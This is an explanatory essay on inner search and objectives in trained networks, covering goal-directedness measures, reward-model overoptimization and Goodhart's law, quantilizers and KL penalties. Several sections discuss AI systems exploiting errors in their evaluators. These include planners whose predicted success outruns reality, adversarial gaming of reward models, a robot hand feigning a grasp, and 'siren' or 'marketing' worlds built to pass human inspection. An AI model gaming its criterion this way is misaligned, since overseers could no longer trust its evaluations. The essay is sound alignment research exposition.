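Route B beats A on energy use and noise, C beats B on speed and noise, and A beats C on speed and energy use. If the robot compares two routes and then compares the winner with the remaining one, it always ends up with the route it considered last. It has searched by a fixed rule, but the result depends on the order in which it considers the routes, and no ranking of the three fits its choices.

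Hudson adds that a single pass through a network allows only a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. Selection and control then differ by degree, and one could even describe a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". If most such approximations have no consistent objective, finding a search in a network may reveal little about the network's objectives. Hudson argues only that this is possible and offers no evidence about how often networks search this way.

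In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. These cases suggest that, in a modest sense, it is neither. A thermostat holds a steady target without searching, and the robot with three routes searches without having a coherent objective. But Hubinger and colleagues were worried about unsafe coherent objectives, and a thermostat's target hardly qualifies. It remains open whether a system could pursue a dangerous objective through unfamiliar situations without searching, and whether capable systems that do search usually have a stable top-level criterion.

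### Why behaviour can point to a different objective

Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the reward function that a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its behaviour. They expect the inner objective to be a better guide to behaviour in new situations, because the system uses the inner objective to compute what it does.

An agent's search criterion can differ from the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour, even when the search works well. For example, an agent might search for routes to doors using a map that always shows a door in the north-east corner. It would go to that corner in every maze, whether or not a door was there, and an observer would reasonably infer that its objective was to reach the corner. If someone corrected the map, the agent would go to the door, wherever it was. A generator that proposed only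 routes to the corner could have a similar effect, because the criterion could only choose among those routes.

In principle, an observer can rule out many wrong guesses about an agent's goal by designing new mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note from earlier work that behavioural experiments can identify the goal under strong assumptions. The observer must be able to design the environments, and the agent must maximize its utility optimally and generalize perfectly. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

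### What measures of goal-directedness can show

Dennett holds that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better the hypothesis "this system is optimizing U" predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

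They use a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that it is after the cheese has to allow for mistakes, so the method considers mice of every level of reliability and, at each level, assumes as little else as possible. The best-fitting model also gives an 80% chance of going to the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same figure for a coin flip:

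MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on agents in a small grid with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal region, even the optimal policy scored lower for the official reward, because doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of aiming at it. They then used the method to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The score for that function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming at those squares in particular, which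 is a narrower goal than the reward for which its policy was optimal.

They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a result only through an intermediate step, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the result. Suppose a robot can deliver parcels only by first charging its battery. Its choices about charging will then be at least as strong evidence that it wants a full battery as that it wants parcels delivered. To tell whether charging is a means or an end, an observer would need a situation in which the robot could deliver parcels without charging.

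The score also depends on which effects the observer measures. Every deterministic system, even a brick, is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system steers, the score may be misleadingly low. The measure also covers only the situations that arise, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

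Low skill can look like a missing goal too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with its abilities − random result)

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with a noisy instrument. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, the model's measured abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. Of the eight models tested in March and April 2025, most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness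 on at least one task, often because they took too few measurements. These results are too old to describe current models. A low score also doesn't show whether the model was following another criterion, such as finishing quickly, or no stable criterion at all.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more radical objection. It asks whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, whether the mouse would accept cream cheese, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Each answer describes a different goal, and there is no natural end to such questions. The paper concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

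This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a goal from limited behaviour, but it is less serious when someone has found the search's criterion and can run it. An engineer could use the criterion to score a plan that leads to cream cheese, without waiting for the mouse to encounter any. She would still have to know how the system's map represents cream cheese, so some ambiguity would remain.

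Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids towards a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt in guiding its moves.

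They also trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. This bears on Demski's distinction between map and world. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a lack of direction. But with only four possible moves, some mistakes will fit an inaccurate map by luck, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 83%).

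A stronger test is to change the model's internal map and see whether its moves change to match. Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions they had used for the probe had no effect. So they could read a rough map from the model's activations, but they did not show that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

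## Why do errors in the criterion matter more when the search is stronger?

The delivery robot has to rank routes by estimated travel time, and some of its estimates are too low. If it compares two routes, a bad estimate may or may not change the choice. If it compares a million, a few will have estimates that are far too low, and the ranking puts those near the top. A stronger search is therefore more likely to end on a route whose travel time the robot has underestimated.

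### A score that is half error

Suppose each candidate has a true value V, and the criterion gives it the score S = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search can use only S, and it keeps the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | True value if the criterion had no error |
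|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half of the winner's score is error, because V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way. For bell curves with mean 0 in general, the expected value of a candidate with score s is

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the score would be true value. The best of 1,024 candidates would then score 7.3 and be worth about 1.5.

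The overestimate, known as the optimizer's curse, grows from 1.5 with 32 candidates to 2.3 with 1,024. Someone who knows the variances can correct for it by halving every score, so that on average the winner is worth its corrected score. But halving doesn't change the order of the scores, so the search still picks the same candidate.

Even so, the true value in the table keeps rising. With errors like these, a stronger search finds a better result, though its score is more misleading. More search can do harm only if the errors are less well behaved.

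### When the highest scores come from the largest errors

Heavy tails are one way this can happen. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, but height is not.

Suppose the chance of an error exceeding x falls as 1/x³, and a search keeps only candidates that score above 20. A candidate worth 0 needs an error above 20 to pass, and a candidate worth 1 needs an error above 19. The better candidate is only 17% more likely to pass. With a cut-off of 100, it is 3% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of value. If the errors followed the bell curve from the table, the better candidate would be about 300 million times more likely to pass a cut-off of 20.

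Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the error is independent of the value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the cut-off rises, the average value of the candidates above it falls back towards the average of all candidates, so in the limit the search gains nothing. If the error's tail instead thins out fast enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value of the candidates above the cut-off grows without limit.

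These results describe what happens as the cut-off goes to infinity, but real searches stop well before that. Suppose that 99% of candidates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, as before. The criterion measures the other 1% badly, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. If the search keeps the top 1/32 by score, about a tenth of the survivors are badly measured candidates, and the survivors' average true value is 1.5. If it keeps the top 1/1,024, nearly all the survivors are badly measured, and the average true value is only 0.35.

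None of these errors is heavy-tailed, so the theorem guarantees that value will eventually recover. But the average doesn't get back to 1.5 until the search keeps fewer than one candidate in a quadrillion. For any realistic search, it is more useful to know that this criterion's errors are much larger in one corner of the pool.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, which are networks trained to score answers the way people would. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used the larger reward model to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Two of the three sets of scores looked light-tailed, and the third was ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they could observe the scores but not the errors in them.

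Their second condition, independence, seems to fail in practice, as they acknowledge. They give an example in which value follows the standard bell curve and only candidates with values between −1 and 1 have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every value, so the criterion looks unbiased. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from these middling candidates, because errors can't raise the scores of the others. Kwa and colleagues say that the average value then tends to 0. Their figures give a limit of 1, because the middling candidates with values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. Either way, even a search of unlimited strength would reach an average value no higher than 1, which about a sixth of all candidates exceed.

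### Measuring the peak

An adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart covers all these cases: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with a proxy as the criterion and measured the gold scores of the answers it selected.

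The proxy score kept rising with n. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α and β depend on the proxy, and R = 0 is the average gold score without any selection. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. With made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at 4 nats, or best-of-147. By 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples, selection has lost everything that it gained. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a genuine prediction.

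In the value-plus-error example, going from 32 to 1,024 candidates raises d from 1.6 to 2.4 and the true value from 1.5 to 2.3, which is close to a straight line. Independent bell-curve error therefore lowers α, making the line less steep, but does not bend it down. The bend comes from β, so it must have a cause other than this kind of error.

Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four forms of Goodhart's law. The value-plus-error example is the regressional form. In the extremal form, selection reaches a range where higher scores no longer go with higher value. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then finds answers far longer than any in the data. In the causal form, a feature correlates with value but doesn't cause it, so selecting for the feature needn't increase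 value. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it better. In the adversarial form, the system that produces the candidates deliberately manipulates the score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to the extremal form. This fits their finding that β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger, because larger proxies should be more accurate on unfamiliar answers. They considered their own models too weak for the adversarial form and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models are capable of it. That warning matters more now than in 2022, when the experiments used models from the GPT-3 family.

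Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Because the gold score comes from a model, the comparison also leaves out a gap that human judges would add, between what they approve and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

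Some training methods use people's comparisons directly and never train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality under these methods, as judged by the language model GPT-4, rose and fell much as it had in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The curve followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d). Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

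A more recent result connects the useful amount of selection to the amount of data behind the criterion. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold model with 70 billion parameters judges the answers, and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. Performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence that the optimization may use. Extra selection helps until K reaches about log M, up to a constant factor, and after that only more data helps. For best-of-n, K grows with the logarithm of n, so the number of samples worth drawing grows as some power of the number of comparisons. The formula fits the experiments closely, with R² (the share of the variation that it accounts for) between 97% and 99%.

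This formula levels off, whereas the one from 2022 turns down. If n is too large, a plateau only wastes computation, but a decline makes the answers worse. Both can happen, according to the paper, but its formula describes only the plateau.

### A planner that outruns its own predictions

Reward models score finished text, but a planner's criterion usually depends on a model of the world, so the search can also exploit mistakes in that model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) studies this in a simulated four-legged robot that has to get through a maze to a place shown in an image. The robot's world model predicts where a sequence of actions will lead. An existing planner, H-JEPA, starts with random action sequences and adjusts them for up to 90 steps to reduce the predicted distance from the goal.

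Liu and colleagues stopped this search at several points and carried out the plans in the simulator, starting from the same state each time.

| Steps of search | Actual error after carrying out the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between it and the actual error, which Liu and colleagues call optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Nearly all of the real improvement came in the first ten steps, and the later steps mostly lowered the predicted error.

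The predicted error of a plan is its actual error minus the optimism of the prediction. A search that follows the slope of the predicted error can therefore lower it by moving towards plans that work better or towards plans whose predictions are more optimistic. Choosing from a fixed list of plans is less risky, because optimism that is the same for every plan on the list leaves their ranking correct.

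To test this, Liu and colleagues had the same world model rank eight plans in each of 300 states, then carried out all eight. The plans came from H-JEPA's search, recordings in the training data, and a generator trained to propose plans for the current goal.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | How often the model picked the best plan (chance is 12.5%) | Actual error of the plan it picked |
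|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Goal-directed generator | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model ranked the searched plans no better than chance. This may be partly because these plans had all come through the same search and were hard to tell apart, which would lower the correlation even without any exploitation. But optimism also averaged 17.4 for these plans, compared with 1.9 for the recordings and 1.2 for the generator's plans.

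The ranking was most reliable for the recordings, but the plan chosen from them was the worst because few of them led to the current goal. When Liu and colleagues simply let the model choose from 100 of the generator's plans, the actual error fell to 20.2, lower than at any stage of H-JEPA's search.

Some search still helped. Liu and colleagues adjusted each proposed plan for a few steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original. In one test, the success rate rose from 84.0% without adjustment to 94.7% with two steps, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. Across three world models, their planner with five steps reached the goal in 89.1% of runs, compared with 67.6% for H-JEPA, and used about 1/26 of the computation.

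This is fairly direct evidence that a search can become too strong for its criterion to guide it well. However, the evidence concerns an explicit planner with a written objective, and the harm was modest, since long searches stopped getting better but did not become disastrous.

### Searching for a world that looks good

Stuart Armstrong describes a more extreme case. Suppose people could inspect possible future worlds, along with plans for bringing them about, and choose the one that impressed them most. An evil AI that had to present these worlds honestly could still design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering in places nobody would inspect.

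He then removes the AI from the story. If such a world is possible, a search through all possible worlds can find it without anyone having designed it. Many more worlds would contain no hidden horror but would still look better to inspectors than they would be to live in. He calls these marketing worlds. A world selected for passing inspection might be full of people who keep announcing how happy they are in case someone is watching, which people in a really good world wouldn't do.

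A fixed series of checks still acts as one criterion, so adding more inspections doesn't solve this problem by itself. The criterion's error is the difference between how good a world looks on those checks and how good it is.

The argument shows that a search could go wrong in this way, but how likely this is depends on how common good worlds are relative to well-disguised bad ones. A good world may be easier to achieve than a bad one with a perfect disguise. Armstrong answers that good worlds are not optimized for inspection, so the highest scores will probably belong to worlds that are. In effect, he claims that near the top of the ranking, it is easier to raise a score by exploiting errors in the criterion than by making the world better. This seems plausible when the inspectors are people who can be manipulated, and much less so when the criterion is something like a proof checker.

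Armstrong recommends a weaker search. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, a random sample of 10¹¹⁰ worlds will contain plenty of acceptable ones and almost certainly no deceptive ones. Another way to weaken the search is to consider only the results of 25 real yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. This works only if none of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself optimizes for inspection.

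Both suggestions require knowing roughly how rare each kind of world is, which nobody knows. Armstrong also suggests setting a standard for an acceptable world and choosing at random among the worlds that meet it. The results of Kwa and colleagues apply to exactly this procedure. If the error is heavy-tailed, raising the standard far enough removes all the benefit.

### Does a sensible agent search for its own mistakes?

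Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks these arguments assume an odd kind of agent. He compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard with a child who wants to work hard. At first they behave alike, but as the first child gets cleverer, he looks for ways to get a high rating, including misleading his mother. The second child has no reason to mislead her, because that wouldn't involve working hard.

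Turner distinguishes using an evaluation from aiming for a high one. A person who thinks of three things to do at the weekend and chooses the one that sounds most fun is not searching all possible plans for the one that would produce the strongest feeling of "fun". *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* develops this view, arguing that values guide an agent's search, including which plans it thinks about next, but are not what the agent tries to maximize. On this view, an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid plans that exploit flaws in its values, because being fooled would get in the way of what it values, so its values would not have to withstand every possible plan.

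Turner therefore advises against building an AI that searches for plans an evaluator rates highly. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner.

Critics replied that the problem comes back in another form. Suppose the designers reward an AI for making diamonds, but once mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds, or reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The AI could come to value pictures or transparent rocks, and pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds. It would not notice a problem on reflection, because by its own values there would be none. Turner's second child is therefore safe only if his mother has given him the right value.

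Another reply concerns an AI that does value diamonds and wants to produce them more cheaply. It finds a process that leaves some impurities, which makes the result a borderline case of its concept of diamond. A search for cheaper methods will keep finding such cases. Turner answers that this AI would want to judge them correctly, whereas an AI that aims at high ratings would welcome a mistake.

Considering only a few plans is not necessarily safe either, as one critic pointed out, because safety then depends on where those plans come from. In the maze experiment, the robot's world model gave useful rankings of sensible proposals but useless rankings of plans from a long search, so Turner is right that strong planning does not require searching for the highest possible rating. The experiment also supports the critic, because the good results depended on a generator that had learned from real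 movements and on engineers who had limited the search, so it does not show a system avoiding flaws in its own criterion.

For the inner searches in trained systems, the disagreement is about what limits the search. A search that keeps improving its candidates against the criterion has many more chances to exploit errors in the criterion than one that compares a handful of proposals from a good generator. Turner gives reasons why a reflective agent would choose the more limited search, but training might produce a system that never reflects on the choice.

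### Limiting the search on purpose

Designers who can't remove the errors from a criterion can limit how strongly the search uses it. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions that people trust, such as human traders' trades, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

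If q is 1/100, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the human traders to take any given action. The expected amount of any harm that the score leaves out is therefore at most 100 times what it was for the human traders, even if nobody knows in advance what kind of harm to look for. For example, if one human trade in a million sets off a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's trades will.

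The guarantee requires a weaker search. In the value-plus-error example, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 achieves an average true value of 1.9, compared with 2.4 for q = 1/1,024. A task that human actions accomplish only once in a trillion attempts would need a q so small that the guarantee would be meaningless. The factor of 1/q can also multiply over successive choices. If a system makes ten choices in a row with q = 1/10, a particular sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely as it would be without quantilization.

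The guarantee covers harms that the score leaves out, but not benefits. If traders also do something useful that the score ignores, such as reporting faulty prices, the quantilizer may rarely pick the trades that go with it. *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only reduce the true value, and that it is not too bad among the demonstrated actions. The second part is reasonable if people who design a score remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Where the assumption holds, quantilizers give the best guaranteed minimum.

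Best-of-n has a similar guarantee built in, because no answer can become more than n times as likely as in a single sample. Best-of-32 can therefore multiply a hidden harm by at most 32, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/32. With that same limit, the quantilizer does slightly better in the value-plus-error example, with an average value of 1.6 instead of 1.5. The long search in the maze has no such limit, since it can reach plans that its starting distribution would practically never produce.

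A KL penalty is the usual limit when designers train a language model against a reward model. The training maximizes

E[U] − β × KL

where U is the reward, KL is the divergence from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the β in the formula for the peak). Unlike a quantilizer, this limits the average change and not the change for each answer. Suppose the rewards have the heavy 1/x³ tail, so that one answer in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before gains about 10 or more in average reward, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. Those answers have become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make no answer more than 1.16 times as likely.

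Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true value is light-tailed, it hardly improves under such a policy. They do not claim that training would find these policies. When the reward is light-tailed, a large gain in average reward requires a large KL divergence. For example, raising the average of a normally distributed reward by ten standard deviations takes at least 50 nats. They also searched for answers that get extreme rewards from one of the open reward models. Giving the best answer they found 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so giving extreme answers occasionally is a useless way to raise that model's average reward.

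For light-tailed rewards, a KL limit bounds how far any light-tailed quantity can move, including harm. The same bound applies to true value, so a strict limit also restricts how much good the training can do. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the penalty lets true value grow without limit if error and value are both light-tailed and independent, but the independence assumption seems to fail.

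Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, the penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. They cautioned that this might depend on their set-up. Stopping early is useful if someone knows where true value peaks, but finding that peak requires a measure of true value other than the proxy.

Another remedy is to cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. This is harmless where extreme scores are certainly errors. But a trading system's real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, and a capped score would be the same for a large loss and a ruinous one.

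Engineers can set n, q, a penalty or a cap when the search runs in ordinary software, but not when training has built the search into a network's layers. The number of candidates such a search considers, and how much they differ from familiar ones, depend on what training rewarded.

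## Why would training produce a system that searches?

A criterion inside a trained network can cause trouble only if training has built a search that uses it, and many tasks don't need search. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network trained on that game gains nothing by comparing moves. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network does gain from search when the tasks are varied or the right behaviour is complicated. Their main argument is a small calculation about where a system's bits of optimization power come from.

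### Tuning rules or building a search

Performing a task to a given standard always requires ruling out some share of the bad ways to do it. Training can rule these out in advance by tuning heuristics, or it can build a search that rules them out whenever the network faces a task. Tuning has to cover every kind of task the network might meet, whereas a search only has to deal with the current one.

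In the model, training has P bits of optimization power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment contains N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. A search that supplies x bits every time it runs costs f(x) bits to build. Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning, and has to divide them among the N kinds of task. Each task therefore benefits from

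(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training ends up with the x that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose P is 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². Making the search slightly stronger then takes 2x bits away from tuning per extra bit of search, or 2x/N bits for each kind of task. This is worthwhile until 2x/N reaches 1, so the best x is N/2, provided f(N/2) is no more than P.

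| Kinds of task (N) | Bits from search (x) | Bits from tuning | Total | Total without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten kinds of task, the search is barely worth having. With 1,000, the formula N/2 gives 500 bits of search, which would take 250,000 units, more than the whole budget. Training can put at most 100 bits into search, which uses the entire budget and leaves nothing for tuned heuristics.

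The result depends mostly on the assumption that N divides the tuning but not the search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to count kinds of task. Variety favours search only if heuristics can't cover it. If 1,000 tasks fall into ten families, and one set of heuristics works for each family, then N is really 10 and the best search supplies only 5 bits.

The model also assumes that a search takes the same effort to build however many kinds of task there are, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same in every environment. But a planner also needs a map of the world it plans in, and a map covering 1,000 kinds of task probably takes more effort to build than one covering ten. If the effort were N times x², the best x would be half a bit for every N, and variety would no longer favour search.

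Another questionable assumption is that starting a search takes so few bits. If it took an extra 2,000 bits, a search would be worth building only if there were more than about 90 kinds of task. The model also adds the two sources of bits, which counts some twice if the heuristics and the search would rule out the same bad plans. And it ignores the limit that running time places on x, although Hubinger and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote.

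They call it a toy model, and it supports only a claim about direction: more variety makes training more likely to produce a search. They suggest that evolution followed this pattern. Plants have fairly simple fixed responses, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met. If the argument is right, developers could make internal search less likely by training many narrow systems instead of a single general one.

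Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that tasks involving people favour search. People often plan, so a network that predicts them may need some way to plan, which it could then use to produce its own outputs.

### Why a short program might be a search

The paper's second argument is about compression. A network that has to output a path through one maze with 10,000 forks, each offering two ways to go, would need 10,000 bits to store the list of turns. A program that finds a path through any maze might take only 2,000. If training favours short programs, it may produce a general maze-solver, even though the network has only seen one maze.

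Similarly, in Go and chess, a single strategy (tree search guided by heuristics) works for a vast number of positions. Compression doesn't help with a task such as labelling random noise, which has no pattern to exploit.

John Wentworth, in *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), explains why training might favour short programs. Imagine a network with 100 on/off switches. If a program requires particular settings for 20 of them, the other 80 are free, so 2⁸⁰ configurations of the network run that program, compared with 2⁷⁰ for a program that requires 30 particular settings. Someone who set the switches at random would get the shorter program 1,024 times as often. The same reasoning is often used to explain why very large networks learn general patterns even when they have enough parameters to memorize their training data.

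However, not every short program is a search. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" is shorter than any path-finding algorithm, and without comparing routes it gets through every maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall. But it wanders into dead ends and can fail in mazes with loops, so rewarding short routes through many kinds of maze would make training more likely to produce a program that compares routes. The compression argument supports general methods, so it supports search only where no simpler general method does well enough.

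### What helps and what gets in the way

Gradient descent might not find a search algorithm even if one would score well, because it moves by small steps that mostly have to improve the score. A half-built planner may be no better than no planner, because a list of candidate routes is useless without a way to rank them. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. They expect search to be easier to reach in larger networks, because these can run a wider range of algorithms.

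Memory should also help. A network that can store the best route found so far can keep searching, but one without memory has to finish every comparison before it produces its output.

A penalty on program length favours search, for the reason given by the maze example. A penalty on running time instead favours heuristics, because training can work out good responses in advance, so the network doesn't have to work them out on each run. Building a tree search into the system by hand also reduces the need for a learned one.

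Evolution had an unusually strong limit on description length, since DNA has to specify a brain using far less information than the finished brain contains. Deep learning sets each parameter directly, so the human brain is weaker evidence for inner search in neural networks than it might seem.

### The objection from fixed computation

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) centres on this difference. He argues that short programs appeal to programmers because programmers' time costs more than computers' time. But short programs can be very slow. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it until it is in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

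Gradient descent adjusts a fixed computation, which Vendrov puts at no more than 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiply-adds in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Leaving any of this capacity unused has no benefit, so a search gets no advantage from being shorter than a set of heuristics. Training favours the search only if it performs better than the best heuristics that would use the same capacity.

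The network can run only a small search. If judging a plan takes 100 million multiply-adds, the network can judge at most 50 plans, and picking the best of 50 provides at most 5.6 bits. If each judgement also takes ten sequential steps, the network can complete only five rounds of judging and revising plans.

Vendrov allows some exceptions to his objection. Search may outperform heuristics in randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Future training methods might also strongly limit length, as DNA does. His objection also does not cover controllers such as the thermostat.

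Commenters disputed Vendrov's claim that gradient descent hardly favours short programs. One argued, much like Wentworth, that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible parameters. Vendrov replied that gradient descent prefers functions with a small norm (roughly, ones that don't use large numbers), which is a different kind of simplicity. His example was a model that is just a table of N × N numbers. Some tables have a description shorter than a list of all their numbers, but hardly any random table does. He also wrote that nobody really knows which kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings, so his argument removes a reason to expect search more than it gives a reason to expect heuristics.

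### A search that compares very little

In his reply, Wentworth said that people who call search inefficient are picturing the crudest kind, which proposes whole plans and discards the bad ones. People mostly work through constraints instead, like the chess player who starts from a threat. A busy person planning a trip to the supermarket first looks for a free hour and then picks a shop on her way, perhaps without ever comparing two complete plans.

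Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that does well by that goal. Such a search needs heuristics to be fast, and heuristics are usually specialized, but there are general ways to produce them. One is to ignore some of the problem's constraints and solve the easier version. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide to which corridors to try first.

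Many heuristics also depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. A busy person, for example, can start with her calendar whether she is planning a meeting or a holiday. A search can also call itself to solve parts of a problem. A planner that accepts any start and destination can look for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by first looking for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Wentworth therefore expects training on varied problems to favour one reusable search routine over many separate ones, because the reusable routine is more compact.

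Vendrov was not persuaded. He answered that people solving a hard problem examine perhaps a few dozen possibilities, which he would not call very search-like. And some methods, such as the standard procedure for solving simultaneous linear equations, solve a wide range of problems without considering any alternatives.

The two are partly arguing about a word, but the disagreement matters. A routine that takes a goal and finds an excellent plan has applied a lot of optimization power to that goal, even if it compared very few plans along the way. The goal can therefore act as an objective without the long list of candidates that Vendrov thinks would take a network too much computation. But as with the phone's route planner, finding such a routine would not reveal the network's ultimate objective.

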